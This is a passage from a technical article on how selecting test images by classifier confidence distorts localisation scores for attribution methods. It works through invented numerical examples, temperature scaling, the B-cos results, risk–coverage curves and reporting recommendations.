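The results of Nguyen and colleagues give an idea of how many images would pass. At a threshold of 0.95, their rule accepted a correct prediction or rejected a wrong one on 64.8% of ImageNet images. ResNet-34 misclassifies about 26.7% of the images, so correct rejections can account for at most that share, and at least 38% of the images must be classified correctly with a confidence of 0.95 or more. The share can be no higher than about 44%, because at most about 6% of the images were misclassified with a confidence of 0.8 or higher.

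A confidence cutoff of 0.95 would discard around 60% of the test images for this network. If the kept images scored 0.10 higher on average than the discarded ones, the cutoff would raise the reported average localisation score by about 0.06.

A sample of 2,000 is enough to detect an effect of that size. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and 800 images pass the filter, the selection effect from filtering the targets has a margin of error of about 0.011. Gradient-based methods need only one or a few passes through the network for each map. RISE would need far more, because step 2 alone takes two million passes at the 1,000 masks per map that Rao and colleagues used.

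Nobody seems to have checked whether unrecognised images get random scores on GridPG, as Böhle and colleagues assumed. If misclassified images averaged close to 0.25, the score of an evenly spread map, they would be right and filtering would remove mostly noise. If those images averaged 0.5, the maps would often highlight the right cell without a correct prediction, and filtering would discard valid test cases.

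The same procedure works without step 4 for tests on single images with bounding boxes. For these tests, the tester should also score a uniform map at each cutoff to detect changes in object size. Comparing images of the same class and similar object size would then show whether confidence is related to localisation independently of those two factors, which the chest X-ray correlation does not establish.

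## Comparing methods and models on filtered images

People usually run localisation tests to compare two attribution methods or classifiers, so the difference between the scores matters more than either score alone. Filtering distorts the comparison less if both are scored on the same images, because whatever makes an image easy tends to raise both scores, but it can still change which method scores higher. If images are filtered separately for each model, the scores can differ even when the models produce identical maps for every image.

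### Two methods on one model

In the CoDA-Net paper, Böhle and colleagues argue that because they scored every method on the same model and images, their selection "does not favour any particular attribution method". They are right that no method gets easier images than another. Using the same images also lets the tester subtract one method's score from another's on each image, which removes the variation the two methods share and makes a small difference easier to detect.

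But the same images can suit one method better than the other. The following illustrative figures use the earlier pool of 1,000 images:

| Images | Number | Method A | Method B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of at least 0.99 | 350 | 0.75 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| Confidence below 0.99 | 650 | 0.53 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.635 | −0.03 |

Method A scores higher than method B on the filtered images but lower on the whole pool. Both results are correct, but a reader who sees only the filtered scores would choose A even for unfiltered images, where B does better.

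The gap on the whole pool is the average of the gaps in the two groups, weighted by their size. So the ranking reverses only if the gap has the opposite sign on the discarded images and is larger there after weighting. Here, the kept images contribute 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0175 in A's favour, and the discarded ones contribute 0.65 × 0.07 = 0.0455 in B's. With the same two gaps, A would also lead on the whole pool if more than about 58% of the images were classified confidently.

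A strict filter makes it easier for two methods to rank differently on the filtered images than on the full pool. If the filter keeps 9% of the pool, a method that leads by 0.10 on those images but trails by just 0.01 on the rest has no lead overall.

Nobody appears to have measured how the gaps between attribution methods vary with confidence, so it is unclear how often such reversals happen. The two Grad-CAM pictures described earlier show how one could arise. The version that explains the probability did better on the cat beside the boxer dog, but the version that explains the logit did better on the axolotl. A strict cutoff would therefore favour the logit version if many of the kept images resembled the axolotl.

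Ranking images by class score may bias the CoDA-Net test in another way. As with the B-cos networks, it favours images on which the built-in map has a large total, and that map is one of the methods being compared.

Methods scored on the same images may also be explaining different parts of the network. Rao and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM normally explains only the part after the last convolutional layer, whereas most gradient-based methods explain the whole network. In DenseNet-121, according to Böhle and colleagues, Grad-CAM explains just one of the 121 layers. When Rao and colleagues applied the methods at the same layers, the differences between some of them essentially vanished. A gap between two methods' scores on the same confidently classified images may therefore come from the choice of layer.

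### Two models that select their own images

Rao and colleagues selected images separately for each network. This does no harm when they compare methods within one network, but differences in scores between networks then reflect the difficulty of the images as well as the quality of the maps. The problem can arise even between two copies of the same classifier.

Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's logits by a constant, $T$. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), citing Guo and colleagues (2017), describes it as the most widely used way to make a trained model's probabilities more reliable. Practitioners choose $T$ on held-out data, typically by minimising the cross-entropy loss.

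With two classes, $c$ and $k$, the confidence in class $c$ depends only on its lead over $k$:

$$p_c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_c - z_k)/T}} \ge 0.99 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad z_c - z_k \ge T \ln 99 \approx 4.6\,T$$

A larger $T$ therefore makes the same cutoff stricter. If a method's values scale with the logit, as they do for Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM applied to logits, a larger $T$ shrinks every value in a map by the same factor, so the map's localisation score stays the same.

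Suppose the 1,000-image pool has two classes and each image is tested on its own. Of the 350 images that pass the 0.99 cutoff at $T = 1$, 150 have a lead between 4.6 and 6.9 and average 0.70, and the other 200 have a larger lead and average 0.7875. The cutoff then gives these results for three copies of the classifier:

| T | Lead needed in the original logits | Images kept | Filtered score |
|---|---|---|---|
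| 0.48 | 2.2 | 550 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 350 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 6.9 | 200 | 0.79 |

All three copies make the same predictions and produce the same normalised maps, but their scores differ by up to 0.08. The copy with the least extreme probabilities ranks first because, in this pool, the maps localise better on images classified with high confidence. It would rank last if they localised worse on those images.

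Choosing a fixed number of the most confident images avoids most of this problem. With two classes, dividing by $T$ preserves the order of the leads, so all three copies have the same top 350 images and the same score of 0.75.

With more than two classes, changing the temperature $T$ can change how some images rank by confidence. Suppose one image has a single serious competing class, with a logit 5 below the top class's, and another has five, each with a logit 6 below. At $T = 1$, the first image has the higher confidence, 0.993 against 0.988. At $T = 0.5$, the second has slightly higher confidence.

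Very confident networks can also give many images a probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1, which leaves their order undefined. The tester can instead rank images by

$$\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = \frac{z_c}{T} - \ln \sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k/T}$$

computed directly from the logits. This gives the same order as the probability but avoids the ties due to rounding.

Ranking removes differences in the scale of the probabilities, but the pictures each network classifies most confidently can still differ, so one network's top 350 may contain more large objects than another's.

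### When changing the temperature changes the map

Maps that explain the softmax probability can change with $T$, because temperature alters how much weight each other class gets. Temperature also affects some perturbation-based methods. *Calibrate to Interpret* (2022) applies temperature scaling to MP (presumably Meaningful Perturbation), which searches for the smallest blur that brings the class score close to zero. After calibration, the maps were smoother and did better on a test that deletes pixels in order of importance. With such a method, two copies of a classifier with different temperatures can produce different maps as well as select different images.

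Other forms of recalibration can also change the maps. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* proposes ten temperatures, each for a different range of how heavily the explanation method has altered the image. Outputs for lightly and heavily altered images are then scaled by different factors, so a map built by comparing them can change.

The temperature in the CoDA-Net paper acts during training, so changing it produces a different network with different maps, whereas temperature scaling after training leaves the network's weights unchanged. A CoDA-Net's output has an upper limit, so dividing it by a larger number forces the network to match its weights more closely to the input before it can become confident. Böhle and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained with higher temperatures localised better but were slightly less accurate.

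### Why confidence differs between models

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Two networks can have similar accuracy but very different calibration. Common training choices also affect how many images pass a confidence cutoff.

Label smoothing trains a network towards slightly less than full certainty. With a smoothing of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target for the true class is 0.9001 instead of 1. If a network matched its targets exactly, a confidence cutoff of 0.99 would discard every image. Real networks don't match their targets exactly, but the cutoff is still much harder to reach for a network trained this way, even if its maps are no worse.

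Calibrating both networks before applying the cutoff makes 0.99 mean the same thing for each, but they can still keep different images. A calibrated network's average top probability equals its accuracy. If its accuracy is 50.94%, the figure for the weakest network that Bansal and colleagues tested, it can give a top probability of 0.99 or more to at most about 51% of images. At 75.59%, the accuracy of their strongest network, the limit is about 76%. The more accurate network may therefore keep more images, including harder ones, which could lower its filtered score.

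### How much selection could explain in the B-cos results

The B-cos papers contain the largest cross-model gaps in this literature. A B-cos network replaces each ordinary weighted sum with one that shrinks when the input and the weights point in different directions. For an input $x$, weights $\hat{w}$ scaled to length 1, and a setting $B$, the output is

$$\hat{w}^{T}x \times |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

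With $B = 1$, a unit computes an ordinary weighted sum. With a larger $B$, it responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, so training pushes the weights towards patterns typical of the class.

Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, converted standard ImageNet architectures into B-cos networks and ran GridPG on 3×3 grids, where a uniform map scores 11.1%. They compared the built-in maps with Integrated Gradients, both on the same B-cos network and on the conventional version. The last two columns here follow from the differences they report:

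| Architecture | Built-in map, B-cos | Integrated Gradients, B-cos | Integrated Gradients, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 85.6% | 59.2% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 91.3% | 57.7% | 27.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.1% | 50.9% | 23.0% |

For ResNet-152, the B-cos network's built-in map scores 63.9 points higher than Integrated Gradients on the conventional network. On the B-cos network itself, the built-in map scores 33.6 points higher than Integrated Gradients, and that part of the gap can't come from the two networks selecting different images. Image selection could explain only the remaining 30.3 points, which is the difference between Integrated Gradients' scores on the two networks.

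It is unclear whether the networks used the same grids. Böhle and colleagues sorted the images by "the models' classification confidence", which could mean a separate ranking for each network or a shared one. If each pair of networks used the same grids, differences between images explain none of the gap.

Selection is unlikely to explain a 30-point difference, even if each network's images were selected using its own confidence. The eleven conventional convolutional networks in the main comparison scored between 21.1% and 27.4% with Integrated Gradients, so differences in architecture and in any separately chosen images together changed the score by only about 6 points. The lowest score on the B-cos versions was 42.5%.

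The selected images would also have to differ implausibly to explain the whole 30.3-point gap. If half of the images selected for the two ResNet-152 networks were the same, those selected only for the B-cos network would have to score 60.6 points higher than those selected only for the conventional one, when tested with the same network and method. Both groups would contain pictures that some network classifies with high confidence, and the ImageNet-X results suggest that such pictures are easy for most networks. Selection might plausibly account for a few points of the gap.

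The training loss is a more likely contributor. B-cos networks use the sigmoid loss, whereas conventional ImageNet classifiers normally use the softmax loss. Gairola and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss improved LRP maps on ordinary networks and consistently improved the built-in maps of B-cos networks. Part of the 30.3 points may therefore come from the loss rather than the B-cos design.

The model's design does seem to affect localisation. Böhle and colleagues trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with the same loss, varying only $B$ from 1 to 2.5. As $B$ increased, localisation improved significantly, while accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.4%.

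These results only cover confidently classified images, which make up about 9% of the ImageNet validation set if the images came from there. For Integrated Gradients on the conventional ResNet-152 to score higher than the built-in B-cos maps on the whole set, it would have to lead by more than 6.3 points on the other 91%. That seems very unlikely, but the gap on the whole set could be much smaller than the 63.9 points measured on confident images. If the gap were 32 points on the remaining images, it would be about 35 points on the whole set.

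A confidence cutoff would have made the comparison harder to interpret. The 2023 networks add a fixed bias to each output that sets the default probability to 1 divided by the number of classes. On ImageNet, the scaled output must therefore reach 11.5 for a probability of 0.99, against 9.2 in the 2022 networks. In a conventional network, a probability of 0.99 depends on how far the class's output exceeds those of all the other classes.

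Ranking also makes it easier to compare training recipes. When Böhle and colleagues trained the B-cos ResNet-152 for 600 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 90, its accuracy rose from 76.6% to 80.2%, but its localisation score fell from 91.3% to 85.3%. The longer recipe included MixUp and CutMix, which combine two training pictures and their labels and so discourage near-certain predictions. Because each network was scored on the same number of grids from its own ranking, the drop more likely reflects a change in the maps than a change in how many images passed a cutoff, though the images may still differ.

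The vision transformers in the same paper should be compared separately. Böhle and colleagues tested them on 2×2 grids to save computation, so a uniform map scores 25% instead of 11.1%. If they again made 500 grids, they would have used only 2,000 images, or 4% of the validation set. A transformer's 74.6% and a ResNet's 91.3% therefore come from tests that differ in both the score expected by chance and how strictly the images were selected.

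### Choosing images for several models

The simplest remedy is to use the same images for every model, as Bansal and colleagues did with their four networks. They found that adding noise to an image changed the gradient maps of the adversarially trained networks far less than those of the ordinary ones. By one measure, the similarity between the maps with and without noise was about 36 times higher for the adversarially trained networks. Every network saw the same images, so an easier selection can't explain this result.

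A rule that requires correct predictions is also unaffected by temperature. Even with a confidence cutoff, scoring all three copies on a shared set of images would fix the earlier example. Only 200 images pass the cutoff for all three, and each copy scores 0.79 on them.

But a shared set leaves out the images that only the better classifier recognises. In this invented example, model X classifies 75% of 1,000 images correctly and model Y 65%:

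| Images | Number | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models correct | 600 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Only X correct | 150 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Only Y correct | 50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Neither correct | 200 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

On the shared set, Y leads by 0.72 to 0.70. If each model is scored on its own correct predictions, Y's lead grows to 0.03 (0.71 to 0.68), partly because X's average includes 150 harder images that Y misclassifies. On the whole pool, X leads by 0.62 to 0.61. The shared set gives a fair comparison of the maps on images both models recognise, but someone choosing a classifier would also want to know how X performs on the images Y gets wrong.

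Keeping an equal share of the pool for each model is a weaker remedy. It corrects for differences in the scale of the models' probabilities and prevents one model from being scored on a much more select group, but the selected images can still differ between models. Suppose two models both score 0.75 on large objects and 0.50 on small ones. If large objects make up 70% of one model's selection and 50% of the other's, their averages are 0.675 and 0.625, even though the two models score the same at each size.

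Matching on object size removes this difference. The tester can pair images with similar object sizes, or average the scores within each size group and give the groups the same weights for both models. With equal weights, both models score 0.625. The same procedure works for classes, and in GridPG the class mix probably matters more than object size.

Matching requires bounding boxes to measure object size, and dividing the images by both size and class can leave very few in each group. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a strict confidence cutoff may leave nothing to match. Matching also can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as clutter. Matching on size and class is safer than matching on confidence, because confidence varies with the training run and matching on it could introduce the same kind of bias that Engstrom and colleagues found in the new ImageNet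 test sets.

When the tester can run all the models, a shared set of images is better than separate sets matched afterwards, because it holds constant the images' unrecorded properties as well as their recorded ones. It is best to start with a random sample from the whole pool and compute a map from every model for each image. For GridPG, the models should share complete grids, since an image's neighbours can also change the score. The tester can then compare the models on all the images, on those that every model classifies correctly, and on those that only some do, without computing new maps.

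## Reporting results so that the effect of selection can be seen

Once a tester has maps for a random sample of the whole pool, showing what the filter did takes little extra work:

1. Write down the selection rule before computing any localisation score.
2. Apply the rule and report the kept share, overall and for each class.
3. Score every image in the sample with every method, including the images the rule discards.
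4. Plot the mean score against the kept share for several cutoffs, with all the methods on one chart.
5. Give the mean score of the discarded images separately.
6. Put control maps that ignore the classifier through the same filter.
7. Add intervals to the means and to the differences between methods.

The written selection rule should state which class's probability is compared with the cutoff, which function produces that probability, and any temperature applied. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, calibrated a two-class classifier of skin lesions with a temperature of 2.28, which lowered its mean top probability from 96.9% to 91.8%. Fewer images would pass a cutoff of 0.99 after this calibration than before it.

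A tester who needs data to choose the cutoff can choose it on one part of the pool and test on the rest. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) did this with a classifier that declines to answer when its confidence is low. Half of the CIFAR-10 validation images were used to find a threshold that would keep the error rate below 2%. On the other half, the classifier answered for 84.7% of the images, with an error rate of 1.5% on those.

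The report should also count the images lost for other reasons. Trędowicz and colleagues tested video explanations on a collection distributed as a list of links. They report that 7,587 of the 10,526 videos on their list were no longer available, which left 706 for testing. They warn that their results are not directly comparable with results on the complete test set. Researchers who filter images by confidence should report similar counts and give a similar warning.

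### The score against the kept share

The model for the chart comes from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a classifier by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its risk, the average loss on those inputs alone. Let $g_i$ be 1 if the classifier answers input $i$ and 0 if it declines, and let $\ell_i$ be a loss between 0 and 1. On a sample of $N$ inputs,

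$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\, g_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

Plotting the risk at every coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. A filtered localisation score corresponds to a point on such a curve, where the coverage is the share of images kept and, with a loss of $1 - L_i$, the risk is 1 minus the score. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that a classifier can reach zero risk by declining every input, so a low risk means little without the coverage, and the same is true of a high filtered score reported without the kept share.

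In selective prediction, a good confidence measure predicts whether the classifier is right, so the risk should fall as the classifier declines more inputs. The localisation curve can rise, fall or stay level. Another difference is what happens to the rejected images. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), the images that the system declines go to a radiologist, whereas in a localisation test nobody looks at the discarded images again unless the tester reports their score.

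The following table gives the points for such a chart, using the earlier invented pool of 1,000 images and methods A and B.

| Cutoff | Kept share | A, kept | B, kept | A, discarded | B, discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.61 | 0.635 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 55% | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 35% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The two curves meet at a kept share of about 80%, and A leads at the stricter cutoffs.

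On a localisation chart, a horizontal line at each method's unfiltered score helps show the selection effect, which is the vertical distance between the method's curve and its line. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this kind of line for risk, because discarding items in arbitrary order leaves the expected risk unchanged at every coverage.

The share of images kept makes a better horizontal axis than the confidence cutoff, whose meaning changes with the temperature. But different confidence measures can keep different images at the same share. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the softmax probability with MC-dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and treats stable outputs as confident. When each measure kept 60% of the ImageNet images, the error rate on those images was 10% with the softmax probability and over 20% with MC-dropout.

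A study that uses several classifiers should plot a separate curve for each. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) trained five classifiers, one on each of five data splits, and calibrated each with its own temperature. It warns that the area under a curve drawn from the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average area under the five separate curves, because the pooled ranking mixes different confidence scales.

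At the strictest confidence thresholds, each point on the chart is based on few images and the curve becomes erratic, so it can reasonably stop at about 100 images. For GridPG, each method needs two curves, one with neighbouring images in the grid drawn from the whole pool and one with neighbours that have also passed the filter.

### When an area hides what the curve shows

Researchers often summarise a risk–coverage curve by the area under it, which spares them from choosing a cutoff. The area gives far more weight to confident images, however. Let $u$ be an image's position in the confidence ranking, from 0 for the most confident to 1 for the least. The image enters the mean at every kept share $c$ above $u$, and its weight there is proportional to $1/c$. Its total weight in the area is therefore

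$$\int_u^1 \frac{dc}{c} = -\ln u$$

An image at the top 1% mark has a weight of 4.6, one in the middle 0.69, and one at the 90% mark 0.11. The most confident 35% of the pool receive 72% of the weight. In the example, if scores don't vary with confidence within each of the four bands, the areas are 0.71 for A and 0.68 for B. A therefore has the larger area, although B scores higher on the whole pool.

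Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, criticise the area under the risk–coverage curve because it gives too much weight to confident mistakes. They propose dividing the loss on the accepted inputs by the size of the whole pool instead of the number accepted. An input's weight in the area then falls linearly from the most confident input to the least confident. The change substantially altered the rankings on five of their six datasets. For methods A and B, it would reduce the imbalance, but A would still rank above B.

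The area under the curve can accompany the curve but shouldn't replace it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the area together with the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) explains that the fixed points are needed because a system can have a good area by doing well at 50–70% coverage, yet do worse than another system at 80%.

Aksoy's paper shows the same problem with a different threshold, the one that turns an attribution map into a mask. Aksoy scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, kept the pixels above a threshold, and computed the mask's IoU with the outline of the skin lesion. Instead of choosing one threshold, Aksoy repeated this at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and took the area under the resulting curve. The test covered 500 images and seven attribution methods, five of which appear here. (XRAI scores whole regions of the image, and SmoothGrad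 averages maps over noisy copies of it.)

| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth of the seven methods at a threshold of 0.3 and first at 0.7, which supports Aksoy's warning that a single threshold can decide a comparison. But the area under the curve, which puts XRAI well ahead, does not show this change in rank either, so someone who intends to show users masks cut at 0.7 needs the full curve.

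Aksoy's figure of more than 200 percentage points comes from comparing a method's area with its own IoU at single thresholds, although the paper describes it as how much the choice of threshold can alter rankings. For plain Integrated Gradients, the area is 33% below the IoU at 0.3 and 203% above the IoU at 0.7, yet the method ranks last at all three thresholds. LIME's area is 10% below its constant IoU only because the thresholds span 0.9 and Aksoy doesn't divide by that width. The Pap smear paper does divide by the width of its range, which makes its area an average.

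Researchers who average over mask thresholds still have to choose which images to include. Aksoy's 500 images contain all 167 melanomas in the test set, and the classifier detects only 60% of melanomas, so it misses the melanoma in roughly 67 of these images.

### Control maps

Control maps don't depend on the classifier, so any change in their scores under the confidence filter must come from the change in which images are scored. A uniform map's score depends on object size, and a centred map's score depends on object position. The pointing game also needs a random map, because a uniform map has no single highest pixel.

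The centred map can score as high as an explanation method, or higher. Trędowicz and colleagues checked how often each map's highest value fell on an annotated hand or object in 300 video clips. The centred control scored 0.70, as high as Integrated Gradients and higher than Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, which scored 0.66. The random control scored 0.44. A reader who saw only the random control would conclude that Layer-CAM localises fairly well.

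The tester should score each control separately on the kept and discarded images. If the centred map's score rises from 0.35 on the discarded images to 0.41 on the kept ones, the easier images probably raise the attribution methods' scores too.

In GridPG, a control map that ignores the class can't reveal a selection effect, because it is the same for all four targets of a 2×2 grid. Its four scores therefore add up to 1 and average exactly 0.25, whatever the images. Such a control can reveal the effect only if the tester places targets that passed the confidence filter among neighbours drawn from the whole pool. An edge map would then score above 0.25 if the confident images contain more edges than the others.

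### Intervals and resampling

The standard error of a mean over $n$ independent images is the standard deviation of their scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it is 0.013 for 350 images and 0.008 for 1,000. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean, which is 0.026 for 350 images and 0.016 for 1,000.

The interval around a filtered score can be narrow even when the filter has changed the score substantially. In the example, method A's selection effect is 0.14, more than five times the half-width of the interval around its filtered score.

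To compare two methods, the tester should subtract their scores image by image and compute the interval from the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the interval for A's lead of 0.05 on the 350 kept images is 0.03 to 0.07, and the interval for B's lead of 0.025 on the whole pool is 0.016 to 0.034. Both intervals exclude zero, so chance in the choice of images would not explain either lead.

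The same image can appear in several grids, which complicates the standard error of the mean score. Suppose a test uses each of 500 images as a target four times, which gives 2,000 scores with a standard deviation of 0.25. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.0056. If two scores for the same image have a correlation of 0.5, the correct standard error is 0.0088, so the confidence interval should be 58% wider.

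The bootstrap, a resampling method, can take account of this if it resamples images instead of grids:

1. Average each target image's scores over all the grids in which it was the target.
2. Draw as many images from the pool as it contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Apply the selection rule again to the drawn images and recompute the kept share, the means and the differences.
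4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Step 3 matters most for ranking rules, because the confidence of the lowest-ranked selected image changes from one draw to the next. *Not Just How Much, But Where* uses 200 draws for its intervals, so only about five results fall beyond each end of an interval.

This procedure still does not account for neighbours shared by different targets. To do so, the tester has to build new grids and compute new maps. Fresz and colleagues recommend repeating the whole experiment with new mosaics, or making more of them, because a random choice of images can happen to be easy or difficult.

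The points on one curve are not independent either, since the most confident images are included at every cutoff, so a method's lead at six cutoffs is not six independent results. Trędowicz and colleagues acknowledge a similar dependence in their average ranks over 54 test settings, many of which share video clips, and use the ranks mainly as a summary.

### What weighting can and cannot correct

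If the kept images have a different mix of sizes or classes from the pool, the tester can weight them to restore the pool's mix. For example, Aksoy's sample contains every melanoma in the test set but only 333 of the 1,336 other lesions, so melanomas make up 33% of the sample compared with 11% of the test set. Counting each of those 333 lesions four times would restore the original proportions. This works because Aksoy drew them at random, so they represent the rest.

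The mix of lesion sizes can affect how methods rank as well as their average scores. In Aksoy's results, Grad-CAM has an area of 0.046 on small lesions and 0.171 on large ones, while Blur IG, a variant of Integrated Gradients, has 0.096 on both. In a set of only small and large lesions, Grad-CAM would have the higher average if more than 40% were large.

Weighting can't make up for the images a confidence cutoff removes, because no image below the cutoff remains to be weighted. Weighting by object size assumes that a discarded image would have scored like a kept image with an object of the same size. In the earlier example with large and small objects, the filtered score was 0.6875 and the unfiltered score was 0.595. Weighting the kept images to match the pool's equal mix of sizes gives 0.625, which is closer but still too high, because the discarded images scored lower at each size. Weighting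 by class has the same weakness, and it can't be done for a class with no kept images.

Without that assumption, the filtered score only loosely bounds the score for the whole pool. If the 35% of images that pass the filter average 0.75 and the others could score anything from 0 to 1, the unfiltered score lies between 0.26 and 0.91. Scoring even a small random sample of the discarded images narrows this range far more than any weighting does.

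### A complete results statement

Evaluation software does little to prompt this kind of reporting. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists six groups of measures in Quantus: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic measures. None of them concerns the choice of test images. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* says that most toolkits concentrate on localisation measures, but its account of them doesn't mention image selection. There appears to be no guideline from 2025 or 2026 for reporting the share of test images kept in a localisation test.

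Two recent papers that use Quantus follow reporting practices that would also suit studies that select images by confidence. *NObSP* (2026) reports several measures and states the bias of each, because none is neutral between types of attribution method. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) supplies its full configurations and random seeds with its code. A study that selects images could also include a list of the images it kept.

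For the invented test of methods A and B, a complete statement could be this short:

> We drew ten images at random from each of 100 classes. Before computing any maps, we decided to keep only images with a softmax probability of at least 0.99 for the true class, without temperature scaling. This kept 350 of the 1,000 images, with at most nine from any class and none from six classes. On the kept images, method A had a mean localisation score of 0.75 and method B 0.70 (difference 0.05, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.07). On the 650 discarded images, A averaged 0.53 and B 0.60. On all 1,000, B scored 0.025 higher (95% interval 0.016 to 0.034). A uniform map scored 0.30 on the kept images and 0.24 on the discarded ones, and a centred map scored 0.41 and 0.35. The intervals come from 2,000 resamples of the images. The supplement lists the kept images and plots both methods' scores for every share of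 images kept.

### Signs that selection may matter in someone else's paper

Few papers give all this, so a reader often has to judge from what is missing. These signs call for caution:

- The paper gives a cutoff or a number of grids but neither the kept share nor the size of the pool.
- It compares scores between models that each selected their own images.
- It says "confidence" without specifying the true or the predicted class, or whether the probabilities were calibrated.
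- It scores maps against boxes or outlines and has no control maps, so larger objects could account for a high score.
- The classes differ greatly in difficulty, but the paper doesn't say how many images of each remain.
- It recommends a method for uncertain or wrong predictions after testing only on confident ones.
- The cutoff is an unusual number, such as 0.93, with no reason given and no results at other values.

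When a paper does give the kept share $\bar{K}$, a reader can check how fragile a comparison is. If A leads by $d$ on the kept images, B leads on the whole pool whenever its advantage on the discarded images exceeds

$$\frac{\bar{K}\,d}{1-\bar{K}}$$

If selection keeps 35% of the images and method A leads method B by 0.05 on them, B needs an advantage of only about 0.027 on the excluded images to cancel that lead over the full test set. If selection keeps 90% of the images and A's lead is still 0.05, B needs an advantage of 0.45.
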